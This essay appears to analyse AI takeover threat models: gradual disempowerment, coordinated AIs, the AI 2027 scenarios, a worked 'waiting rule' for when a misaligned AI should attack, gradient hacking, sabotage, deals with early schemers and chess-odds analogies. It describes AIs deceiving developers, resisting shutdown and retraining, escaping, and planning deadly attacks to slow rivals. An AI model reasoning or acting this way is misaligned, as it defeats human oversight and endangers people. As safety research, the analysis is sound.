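Kulveit and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small changes, even if no AI is openly hostile and no single advance in AI is decisive. Governments have had to take some account of what their citizens want because they need citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do the work and generate the state's revenue, that pressure weakens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling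 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this process, in which companies adopt capable AI widely, workers lose their jobs, and people can no longer afford what they need to live.

The bootstrapping objection is weak against this version, because no weak actor has to survive a series of dangerous steps. A failed product or a bankrupt AI company does not end the process, since a competitor can take over the business. Interruptions may still slow it down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress is uninterrupted. A long chip shortage or a financial crash could give people time to notice what they had lost and take some of it back.

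### One AI or many

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes several ways in which AIs could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The simplest is a unilateral advantage, in which one AI could take over without help from any other. Several AIs have a coordination advantage if they could take over together and are able to arrange it. They have a correlation advantage if people would lose control when enough AIs happened to seek power during the same period, short or long, even without arranging it.

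Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent a unilateral advantage, and should try to, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. But this may require other powerful AIs. If Agent A is safe only because Agents B, C and D can stop it, all four together may be able to overpower everyone else. People could try to keep them from communicating secretly, but that would not stop them from acting separately at about the same time. If they act over a longer period, people have more chance to deal with one AI before the next acts.

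The distinction weakens the bootstrapping objection, because a group of AIs can hold an advantage that none of its members could build alone. Suppose ten AI systems each run a tenth of a country's infrastructure, and people would lose control if at least six of them turned against their owners in the same year. If each system independently has a 10% chance of turning that year, the chance of losing control is about one in 6,800. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared flaw turns all ten together, the risk rises to about 5%. Having many AIs protects people only if the systems don't share such flaws, and developers who use similar data and training methods may produce systems that do.

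The race ending of *AI 2027* uses more than one of these routes. Agent-5 gains control of the American side through the powers its owner grants it, and DeepCent's AI has similar influence in China. The two AIs can make a deal, so neither has to defeat the other. Christiano's cascade is closest to a short-term correlation advantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* fits the scheme least well, since people may lose control before any AI or group of AIs could win a contest for it.

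### What people had handed over by late 2026

AI developers have delegated most readily in their own work. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, although Google DeepMind found that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Anthropic has published a graph of how far AI has automated the company's research and development tasks. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend, which would reach a fully automated researcher in late 2027.

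Letting an AI write code does not give it the authority to decide what to build. Even if an AI writes every line of a program under a manager's direction, the manager can still reject the result. Agent-5's position in late 2027 requires that authority as well. Writing code may lead to authority over time, because managers who approve thousands of good changes tend to check later ones less carefully. The 88% figure shows that this shift had not gone very far at one large developer by October 2026.

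People have handed over much less in factories. Google DeepMind's November 2026 announcement of its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model described a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a general-purpose machine, but at that rate a job requiring twenty such actions in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake, would succeed only about 44% of the time. The trial also took place in a working factory with many people who could step in.

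On this evidence, AI research is ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, while the robot economy has barely begun. This is consistent with the scenario, in which mass production of robots starts only in 2028, after superintelligence can design and direct it. But the best evidence therefore concerns the early grants. There is no comparable trend to extrapolate for the later grants, which would make the AI independent of human labour.

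### Owners, supervisors and rivals

Whoever grants a resource usually keeps some control over it. A company can revoke an AI's passwords, cap its spending or move its work to another model. Unlike the victim of a theft, the company knows where its computers are and has a legal right to turn them off. It may also see the AI's work every day. An AI that wants more than the company intends to give it therefore has to misbehave where supervision is closest, or behave well until supervision weakens.

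Whether owners would use their powers depends partly on how much harm using them would do. Suppose a government judges that leaving a misaligned AI in place would do 100 units of harm, and that shutting it down would remove the danger but do 2 units of harm. The government should then order a shutdown as soon as it thinks the chance of misalignment is above 2%. If the economy later depends on the AI so much that a shutdown would do 40 units of harm, the threshold rises to 40%. The harm a misaligned AI could do may grow as well, which would lower the threshold again. But officials would see the harm from a shutdown immediately, while they might still disagree about whether there was any danger.

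Competition has a mixed effect. The committee voted 6–4 against stopping mainly because China was two months behind and might have taken the lead. Yet a customer with several suppliers can leave one it distrusts. In the January 2026 variant from AI Futures Project, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors. The public becomes alarmed earlier, after one competitor's product removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software and four patients die. The government becomes more willing to act, has Agent-4 and a competitor's model test each other, and orders Agent-4's shutdown.

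Agent-4 has prepared for this. Escaping on its own would leave it with few computers and no powerful allies, so it treats that as a last resort and first lets Chinese hackers steal it. When China also freezes it, it hides copies around the world and then leaks itself to the public. More than a dozen governments agree to run it because they fear American dominance more than they fear Agent-4. The United States responds with sanctions and offers to share 15% of the country's AI computing power among states that accept inspections.

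Even with military systems in several countries, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate only a 10% chance of taking over. They bargain instead and receive three-quarters of the resources in space, while a mostly trustworthy AI manages the rest for the United States and its allies. Rival owners make it hard to withdraw every grant, but in this story the rivalry among AIs also prevents any one AI from gaining everything. The result depends on at least one powerful system being on people's side, and the variant's author admits to being more optimistic about that than the rest of the group.

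Another objection is that the handover would be slow. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI could transform society but expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on technical progress. A hospital or an army has to retrain people, rewrite its rules and decide who is liable before it can rely on a new system. If this is right, a handover like the one in *AI 2027* would take much longer than three years, and people would have many more chances to see problems and reverse course. Kapoor et al. also want institutional reform and a more resilient society, so they don't assume that slowness alone will keep people safe.

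*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from a similar view of human institutions but reaches a more worrying conclusion. If technology advances ten times as fast while people think and meet at their usual speed, they have less time for each decision. At that pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

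The disagreement is about whether an institution can benefit from AI without first adapting to it. An army can't put an AI in charge of its supply system until it has connected the warehouses, which supports Kapoor and colleagues. But an official can start following an AI's advice in an afternoon, and an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or armies. Slow institutions might therefore delay giving AIs robots and weapons much more than giving them influence over decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, so that no single handover of power becomes too large.

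### When a grant becomes irrevocable

A resource that its owner can withdraw is a margin against only some setbacks. Borrowed servers protect an AI from a broken chip or a failed experiment as well as its own would, but not from the owner, who can take them back. They become the AI's own margin only when the owner can no longer withdraw them, or when losing them would no longer set the AI back much.

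Formal ownership is a poor guide to when that happens. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions in mid-2028, but the authorities almost always agree, and it has completely subverted their monitoring. *AI 2027* places the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack. For part of that time, people cannot stop the AI, but it still needs them. It has a wide margin against its nominal owners but is still exposed to a general collapse of the economy that supports it.

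Some resources are also easier to recover than others. A government can cut off a data centre's electricity, but it can't be sure of retrieving a copied set of weights, and an official can't take back a secret after telling it to an AI. Robots fall somewhere in between. A few thousand robots that depend on a company's network are easy to stop, but a group of factories that can make its own robots, chips and power might keep running without any human customers.

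The most important step for an AI is therefore to turn something revocable into something it can keep. Agent-4 does this when it builds its own goals into a successor, using research time that OpenBrain could have withdrawn. The East India Company did much the same when it exchanged Mir Jafar's goodwill for the revenue of Bengal. Until the AI completes this step, its margins against its owner are thin, however many computers it is using, and it may lose all those computers if it fails or gets caught. It might also lose its position to a newer model while it waits.

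The owner may not know when the exchange has happened. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that the machines ignore it. The leaders try to respond, but their response depends on the same machines. Regular practice shutdowns could reveal some kinds of dependence earlier, for example by showing that a hospital can't work for a day without its AI. They would be less useful for judging the AI's intentions, because a system that expected to be switched on again the next morning would have little reason to resist.

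## Whether a weak AI would wait or act early

Gaining a safety margin takes time, whether it comes from copying, alliances or gifts. Cortés needed almost two and a half years between his landing and the fall of Tenochtitlan, and in *AI 2027* nearly three years pass between Agent-4's arrival and the final attack. An AI that can stay safe for that long can put off the most dangerous steps until it has resources to spare, which would answer much of the bootstrapping objection. Otherwise, it has to act while its margin is thin or give up.

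### What an AI could lose by waiting

Suppose that a model still in training has a goal its developers did not intend, and understands its situation well enough to hide it. Defenders of takeover scenarios usually expect such an AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win. But its developers keep training it in the meantime, and each round could replace its goal with another. If its goal changed from filling the world with paperclips to filling it with pencils, people would hardly care, but the paperclip AI would lose everything it wanted.

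There is some reason to think the goal would survive. An AI that behaves well only to pass its training gets the same scores whatever it ultimately wants, so training doesn't select against the goal. Training could still alter the goal as a side effect of improving something else. The AI might try to prevent this by behaving in training in ways that steer its own development, which researchers call gradient hacking. Sable does something similar in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

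Gradient hacking, in which an AI influences its own training to protect its goal, is probably very difficult, so it matters whether an AI learns to do this before it could take over. If it does, training gives it no reason to hurry. If it learns only later, the first takeover attempt may come from a weak and under-prepared AI. That AI might be worse than people at many tasks and far better at others, as current models are.

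Developers may also drop a model for reasons that have little to do with its behaviour, such as a competitor releasing a better one or a new chief executive changing the company's plans. These risks are probably smaller than the risk from training, but the AI can do less about them, so they limit how long even a skilled gradient hacker can wait.

### When waiting pays

Let p be the chance that an attempt would succeed if the AI made it now, and s the chance that the AI reaches that moment with its goal and its opportunity intact. Seen from the start, its overall chance of success is p × s. Waiting raises p and lowers s, so it pays as long as p grows by a larger proportion than s shrinks. If h is the rate at which the AI risks losing its opportunity, the AI should wait while:

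(dp/dt)/p > h

Suppose an attempt today has a 1% chance of success, and that this chance doubles every year until it reaches 100% after 6.6 years. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. If the AI has a 70% chance of surviving each year, a year of waiting multiplies its overall chance of success by 2 × 0.7, or 1.4, and waiting the full 6.6 years raises it to about 9%. If it has only a 40% chance of surviving each year, a year of waiting multiplies its overall chance by 0.8, so it does better to act at once, even with a 99% chance of failure. The choice doesn't depend on the starting figure of 1%. An AI with a one-in-a-million chance should also act at once if it expects that chance to grow too slowly to offset the risk of not surviving the wait.

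A goal may also change gradually. Suppose that each year of training gives the AI a new goal that is worth only 80% as much as the old one, judged by the old one's standards. In the 70% case, waiting then multiplies the value of the AI's prospects by 1.12 a year instead of 1.4. Waiting is still better than acting early, but over 6.6 years the value grows about twofold instead of ninefold.

A chance of success can't keep doubling as it approaches 100%, and this affects how long an AI should wait. A more realistic assumption is that the odds double. Odds of 1 to 99 then become 2 to 99 after one year and 4 to 99 after two, but an AI that has reached an even chance gains only 17 percentage points from the next doubling. Under this assumption (dp/dt)/p equals k(1 − p), where k is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Setting this equal to h gives the chance of success at which the AI should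 stop waiting:

p = 1 − h/k

| Chance of surviving each year | Best time to act | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Overall chance, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | After 12.7 years | 99% | 87% |
| 90% | After 9.1 years | 85% | 32% |
| 70% | After 6.5 years | 49% | 5% |
| 40% | At once | 1% | 1% |

Only an AI in very little danger should wait until it is nearly certain to win. One that faces a 30% risk each year should attack when it is still slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. The last column also suggests that people gain by making it dangerous for the AI to wait, for example by retraining and replacing models often. The AI then attacks earlier, but its overall chance of success falls.

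### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected to offer it in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was likely much better than GPT-6 Astra, released only in September, especially at working without human help.

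On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Neither behaviour is evidence that it planned a takeover. Cancelling a release doesn't delete a model, but it does deny it the millions of users and the outside computers that Sable gained when Galvanic released it.

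If OpenAI had kept to its plan, GPT-6.1 Astra would have succeeded GPT-6 Astra after a month or so. If an AI's chance of success doubles yearly, waiting one month raises it by about 6%. An AI that expected to be replaced every month would therefore benefit from waiting only if it had more than about a 94% chance of surviving each replacement. Companies usually keep an old model in service for a while after releasing a new one, which makes replacement less dangerous than deletion.

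The case also shows that the danger depends on how the AI behaves. OpenAI's testers stopped a model that misbehaved where they could see it, but a model with worse intentions and more self-control might have passed. Testing and retraining therefore tend to remove impatient AIs, so widely deployed AIs may be better at waiting than the average AI that developers train.

### Rival AIs

Other AIs may be a greater threat to a misaligned AI than retraining. In a simple mathematical model from 2022, each AI has a goal that it pursues without limit and that no other AI shares. An AI that aims to turn the universe into paperclips is in conflict with one that aims to turn it into pencils, and may be just as much in conflict with version 2 of itself if that version aims for a different paperclip design. Each AI first has to defeat humanity, which it does with probability p, and then its rivals. With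 N equally strong AIs, each has an overall chance of success of p/N. A newcomer with better methods can count as more than one rival, and one that starts too late to catch up counts as less than one.

Suppose that an AI starts with no rivals and a 1% chance against humanity, that this chance doubles yearly, and that the number of competing AIs, including itself, grows by half each year. Its overall chance then grows by a third each year and reaches about 7% when its chance against humanity reaches 100%. It should then attack immediately, because each new rival lowers its overall chance. A faster plan can also be better even if it is riskier. If another plan would give the AI a 50% chance against humanity after three years, its overall chance would be about 15%, more than twice as high.

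But if rivals multiply faster than p grows, the AI's overall chance is highest on the first day, so it should attack at once, however small that chance is. On this model, the AIs that are worst at improving themselves have the most reason to attack early, and people would see many failed attempts.

A third possibility is that an AI slows its rivals down. It could sabotage AI companies, or arrange for a competing AI to attack and kill a few hundred or a few thousand people, which might frighten governments into restricting new models. In one version, the scheme temporarily halves the AI's own chance of success in the third year but cuts the growth in the number of rivals to 20% a year, and eventually raises its overall chance from 1% to 2%. If the scheme takes six years to work, there are too many rivals by then, and an immediate attack is better again.

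AIs could also share knowledge and attack humanity together, but such an alliance would be unstable. Suppose that two AIs each have a 50% chance of final victory if both wait. If one betrays the other, the traitor has a 51% chance and the victim 10%, and if both strike, each has 20%. Each AI does better by striking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 20% instead of 50%. This prisoner's dilemma depends on the one percentage point that an AI gains by betraying a partner that waits. If betrayal gave the traitor only a 49% chance, neither AI would want to strike as long as it expected the other to wait.

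Alliances might also fail because every other AI wants to stop whichever one is about to win. The other AIs might even help people defeat it, then turn on the next leader. People could benefit from this for a while, but the other AIs would protect them only from plans that also threatened the AIs themselves.

The model makes strong assumptions. AIs that can inspect one another's code might agree to merge their goals in proportion to their strength, for example by filling the universe with 70% paperclips and 30% pencils. An AI that would be content with a small share of the world doesn't have to fight everyone. The number of rivals may also grow slowly, because only a few companies can afford to train the leading AIs, even though each company releases new versions often.

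Critics also argued that early attacks are less reassuring than they seem. An AI that attacks early because it expects stronger AIs to stop it must think that those AIs will either be misaligned or serve people. If they are misaligned, its failed attack gives people very little time to respond. If they serve people, its attack was never the main danger. This argument leaves out the case in which the failed attack persuades people not to build the stronger, misaligned AIs.

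### Competing conquerors

Cortés also had competitors. Other Spaniards already knew about Mexico in 1519, and European power in the Americas was growing. The Aztecs could have beaten his expedition if a few events had gone differently, so it would have been safer for Spain as a whole to send a larger force some years later. But Cortés would probably not have led that force. Alvarado lost out in this way when he reached the northern Inca lands in 1534, after other Spaniards had already arrived.

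On this analogy, several groups of AIs might be growing stronger relative to humans while each watches the others. The first to act could gain an advantage over the rest by seizing valuable, lightly defended resources such as data centres. But it would also start a war with humans, possibly before it could win. A group with human allies might be able to act sooner than one without them, so the safety margin that allies provide may also lead to an earlier attack. The analogy also suggests that a weaker AI that needed people's obedience might use terror, as Cortés did when he burned villages in Tlaxcala, whereas an AI that could win easily would not need to.

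Under this argument, as in the 2022 model, competition favours early action. An early attack can still succeed, as Cortés's did, and defeating the first one may not be enough. If the Tlaxcaltecs had killed Cortés in September 1519, other expeditions would have followed with better information about the country. Similarly, people who defeated one group of AIs would still have to deal with the others, and with the companies training more.

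### Near-certainty or a premature war

Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have argued about whether a failed AI attack would warn people. The book's defenders expect a capable AI to see that waiting is better and hold back until it can confidently outmanoeuvre humanity. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes similar but milder assumptions, that an AI attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success and that it judges that chance reasonably well.

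The sceptics answer that people often start wars too soon. Some of these wars are foolish. Others follow from the waiting rule, as when Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, partly because an American oil embargo was draining its reserves and delay would have left it weaker. A failed attack by an AI would give governments clear evidence in place of speculation, and might create the political will to stop development.

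The defenders accept that weaker AIs may start foolish wars and that people may learn from them. But they argue that an AI that can reliably win a war would be smarter than one that can only start one, would make different choices, and might escape the safeguards that had contained the weaker AI. On their view, people still have only one attempt at making the stronger AI safe. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such a warning would solve the technical problem, but a weaker reply to the sceptics' main point, that after a warning people might never build the stronger AI.

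It is also unclear how rational the first dangerous AIs will be. Current agents are relatively poor at long plans and at recovering when a plan goes wrong, and the first ones able to do serious harm may share this weakness. If so, some would break out too early and others would wait too long. But an AI with even a 5% chance of overpowering humanity would probably have to reason well about most things. It might still reason badly about its own goals and its future versions, since developers have little incentive to train that skill.

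The sceptics also argue that if an AI could plausibly win a war against humanity and does nothing hostile, that is some evidence that it isn't hostile. Suppose someone initially thinks an AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that 60% of misaligned AIs would have tried something visible by now. If nothing has happened, the chance of misalignment falls to about 29%. If only 5% would have done so, the chance falls to just 49%. The argument is therefore persuasive only to people who already think most misaligned AIs would be impatient. Even then, the evidence comes late, because an AI's inaction reveals little until it is strong enough to have a real choice.

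People's fear of an AI could push it to act early. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects humans to shut it down. Each side may have an incentive to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Preparing for a shutdown raises h in the waiting rule. The table suggests that this lowers the AI's overall chance of success, but it may also provoke an attack by an AI that would otherwise have been willing to bargain.

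### Successors with the same goals

Replacement matters much less to an AI whose successor wants the same things. Suppose that an AI has a 60% chance of being replaced each year, and that half of its possible successors would share its goal. The chance that an AI with that goal is still in place a year later is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. That is enough to change the AI's best choice in the doubling example from attacking at once to waiting 6.6 years. Cortés couldn't wait because he wanted wealth and office for himself. If he had only wanted Mexico to be under the Spanish crown, he could have let someone else conquer it.

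Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* examines how much an early AI could rely on this. The paper defines an early AI as one with no more than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor. In its opening story, a company fully automates software engineering in March 2028 with a misaligned model named CoCo-Q. The model would like to take over but knows it would fail. It mostly does its work, sometimes sabotages safety research in ways that are hard to detect, and never attempts a takeover. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, a more capable misaligned model, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

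CoCo-Q gives people no warning, although it is too weak to win and will soon be obsolete. Under the waiting rule, it would attack at once if it cared only about its own chance of victory. But it loses little by committing small acts of sabotage, which may help a later AI that shares some of its goals, whereas a failed attack would make people more careful with that AI.

Redwood Research doubts that an early AI could count on such a successor. If the early AI cares about its own survival or welfare, no successor would satisfy it. If its goal arose largely by chance, the next training run may well produce a different one, and developers could make this likelier by changing the training data. A later AI might reward an earlier one for its help, but the two can't agree on terms beforehand. The early AI could also try to train a successor to be loyal to it, as Agent-4 does, but it would have to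 solve a problem that its developers had failed to solve, with less feedback and without being noticed. This would become easier once AIs carried out most of the training themselves.

### Trade, persuasion and deals

An AI that is too weak to attack and too insecure to wait has other options. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* points out that people's tastes and opinions change all the time. An AI could influence them without first gaining control of the world. It might argue openly for its values, earn money through ordinary trade, or seek legal rights. Its arguments could still influence people after its developers deleted it. An AI that starts with a small share of the world's wealth might prefer to increase that share peacefully, as long as trading is easier than stealing.

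Conquest has been more profitable than trade in some periods of history and less profitable in others. By one rough estimate, investment in roads, irrigation and other improvements raised production per person in the Roman empire by perhaps 25% in three centuries, while conquest increased its population about twelvefold. Industrialization reversed this, because factories made investment much more profitable and war destroyed the factories. AI could make conquest attractive again, because an AI that can copy its best workers and rebuild quickly loses less in a war than a modern country does.

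Peaceful options can also expose an AI, as early attacks do. If an AI openly promotes unusual values, its developers will learn that it has them and will probably retrain it. An AI might therefore end up with either almost no influence or enough to resist correction, and rarely stay in between. This is less true of an AI that persuades people so gradually that nobody objects.

A deal with the developers could avoid the retraining problem. Redwood Research proposes that a company pay an early misaligned AI, for example by donating to a foundation that represents its interests, if the AI reveals its misalignment, stops its sabotage and helps make later models safe. Suppose the early AI has a 1% chance of controlling the future, a later misaligned AI has 50%, and people have 49%. If the early AI's help cut the later AI's chance to 20%, people would have 80%. They could then promise the early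 AI a twentieth of the resources they controlled. Its expected share would rise from 1% to 4%, and people's would rise from 49% to 76%.

Both sides have reasons to distrust such a bargain. Redwood Research's *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* draws on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational states sometimes fight destructive wars. States may hide what they know, want something that neither will divide, or be unable to commit to an agreement. The commitment problem is the most serious here, because an AI that has confessed has little power to make the company keep its promise and no legal standing to sue. The paper therefore suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that little depends on long-term promises.

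Deals also require an AI that wants something people can identify and provide. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that it is hard even to discuss the idea without treating AIs as human. An AI with nothing to reveal might also accept a deal because agreeing seemed helpful. Still, the possibility of a deal weakens the claim that an AI under pressure must attack. A 1% chance of victory is much less attractive when the AI has a credible offer of 4% than when its only alternative is nothing.

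### Whether people would heed a failed attempt

After a failed attack, people can learn how to stop the next one, and they may also decide to stop building dangerous AIs. Suppose that ten AIs attack in turn, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attacker's chance, that falls to about 19%. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the first attack, because people have no earlier failure to learn from.

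The lessons from early attackers may not apply to AIs that hide better, however. People will mostly catch AIs that are too weak or careless to hide. An AI that can conceal its plans for years may have different flaws, so methods that developers test only on the AIs they catch could fail on it. Developers might also train away the behaviour that exposed the early attackers but leave the underlying goals in place.

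Political reactions are even harder to predict. An attack that killed thousands of people and left no doubt about its cause would probably bring strict controls. A less obvious failure might look like a software fault or a human user's crime, and the company responsible would have an interest in describing it that way. Fear of a rival can also outweigh the evidence, as it did in the committee's vote on Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that apparent success in aligning an AI could make governments, companies and the public complacent. A company that had stopped one attack and corrected the model might give the next model more freedom because it believed its safeguards had worked.

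## How far skill and concentration replace resources

An AI that has to act while its margin is thin could still succeed if it made very few mistakes. In the ten-step plan, raising each step's chance of success from 90% to 99% helps as much as giving every step a backup, without doubling the resources needed. But this works only for failures that skill can prevent. A more skilled traveller might choose a better road but would still find no horses at the last station. Chess players can roughly measure what skill is worth by removing pieces from the stronger player's side until the contest is even.

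### An ordinary player against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, likened a war between humanity and a superhuman AI to a chess game between an amateur and a grandmaster. He thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a game, since the amateur could not expect to win. In 2023 the blogger titotal tested this comparison in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* using material odds, a handicap in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing.

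Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. A master is rated around 2200. The blogger was rated about 1100, and Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, about 3550. With equal pieces, the formula gives the weaker player roughly one chance in 1.3 million. The results changed greatly when Stockfish played with fewer pieces.

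| Missing from Stockfish's side | Human's extra material | Human's approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 90% |
| Two bishops | 18% | 50% |
| Rook | 14% | 2% |

The samples were small, with ten games in the first row and about fifty in the last, of which the human won one. The gap between two bishops and a rook is large because a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so the players were nearly equal for the first twenty moves or so. By the time the extra rook could join in, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. The Prussian reserves of 1806 also came into action too late.

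From these games, titotal concluded that some imbalances are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome, but did not claim to know how large the imbalance would have to be in a war with an AI. The conclusion is hard to dispute, since even a perfect player with only a king cannot beat a competent opponent with a full set of pieces. The figures in the table are easier to dispute, because Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent.

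Stockfish picks its moves assuming its opponent will reply as well as possible. If every move loses against perfect replies, it tends to pick one that delays the loss. It won't set a trap that a strong player would see, even when an 1100-rated player would probably fall into it. Its developers had also tuned it for games with equal pieces. Critics pointed out that grandmasters play differently when they give a handicap, and that some have beaten strong amateurs after deliberately losing a queen in the opening. On this view, the experiment gave only a lower bound on what skill can do.

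### Engines trained to play from behind

Volunteers on Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, soon showed that the critics were right. They began with ordinary networks and a setting called contempt, which makes the program choose moves as if its opponent's replies will be weaker. This worked tolerably with one knight missing and badly with more. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), networks that started a game without a bishop evaluated positions almost as if it were still on the board.

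The volunteers then trained a network specifically for handicap games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that they used games in which the existing program, playing without one knight, faced another program that imitated strong human players. The network could therefore learn which positions people tend to get wrong. Two results in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) suggest how much this helped. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the old version at knight odds, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, lost to the new version, with one win, six losses and seven draws.

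*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that, with the older search method, more calculation improved handicap play only up to a point. Beyond that, the program went back to moves that suit a perfect opponent and became weaker in handicap games. A modified search that examined the same number of positions per move raised the program's win rate from 35% to 58% when it played without a queen.

According to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps choose the bots' settings, the queen-odds bot had won 338 one-minute games, drawn 50 and lost 58 against players with one-minute ratings above 3000 on the website Lichess (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). By contrast, an amateur with a queen's advantage had beaten Stockfish nine times in ten.

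One-minute games exaggerate the effect, because people blunder when they have no time to think. A stricter test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, with 90 minutes per player and 30 seconds added for each move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook, against opponents whose ratings averaged 2166. Prize money gave the opponents a reason to try. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, while moving at blitz speed and playing up to twelve games at once on a home computer. Its score of 22 points out of 31 corresponds to a rating of 2321. Leela's true rating at these odds may be higher, because most of the opponents were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings.

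| Opponents | Leela's missing piece | Time per player | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 |
| Jerusalem players | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8, 1, 0 |
| Joel Benjamin, former US champion | Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1, 5, 2 |

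In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore the Leela bot over 30 consecutive blitz games when it gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored more than 86% in the first 300 games, at three minutes per player. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. After several more days Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize by 20 points to 14, despite a losing record on his first day. None of the other grandmasters and international masters reached an even score. On 21 March Kaufman opened a second challenge, in which Leela plays without either knight.

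Together these results place the balance point much further from equality than the 2023 experiment did, but a balance point still exists. Kaufman estimates that with long time limits, a player rated about 2400 should score evenly against Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds.

### Complications and exchanges

In a handicap game, the side with more material benefits from equal exchanges, as the larger army does from equal losses in war, and the other side wants to avoid them. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Without its queen, Stockfish starts with 30 points against 39. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, it has 18 against 27, so the opponent's advantage has grown from 30% to 50%. Exchanges also leave fewer pieces that could combine in a trap. The 2023 strategy was to exchange whenever possible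 and check each move for simple threats.

This still works against Leela if the handicap is large enough. In a discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a near-beginner who had played about fifteen ordinary games of chess described taking about nine attempts to beat the bot when it started without its bishops and knights. Once Leela had only a king and a rook left, the beginner could consider each of its possible replies.

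Leela wins by avoiding exchanges, keeping the position closed or confusing, and making the game long. In the queen-for-knight challenge, people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it. Kaufman explained in *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026) that players rarely lose to one trick alone. They use up their time under pressure, make an error that still leaves them ahead, and then lose the rest of their advantage little by little.

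A simple model shows why the length of a game and the complexity of its positions both matter. Suppose the player with extra pieces makes a serious error on 3% of moves in complicated positions and 1% in simple ones, and that errors are independent.

| Kind of game | Moves | Chance of making no more than one error | Chance of making no more than three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated | 70 | 38% | 84% |
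| Simple | 40 | 94% | Over 99% |

A player whose advantage can absorb three errors is fairly safe even in a complicated game, while one who can absorb only one needs to simplify quickly. Leela, by contrast, starts with almost no room for error. Its thin-margin strategy works because its moves are extremely reliable and its opponent's are not.

The larger side may also have less slack than it seems. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90–92%. Despite the extra rook, they had to play almost perfectly to win. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that a knight is worth around a thousand rating points to an international master and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Similarly, a government that owns most of a country's computers may have a smaller margin than its share suggests, because it may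 not know how to use them against an AI.

Time to think helps the side with more material. Leela always moves quickly, so a longer limit matters almost entirely to the human. Its rook-odds results correspond to a rating of 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the long games at Jerusalem. This gap of about 600 points is larger than the 500 or so that Kaufman would normally expect between fast and slow play. Kaufman suggested in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Hikaru Nakamura, a top grandmaster, would be about level with the bot at knight odds if he had ten minutes rather than three, or at rook odds in blitz. The second guess was too generous to Nakamura, who lost the rook-odds match by 9.5 to 4.5, as Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

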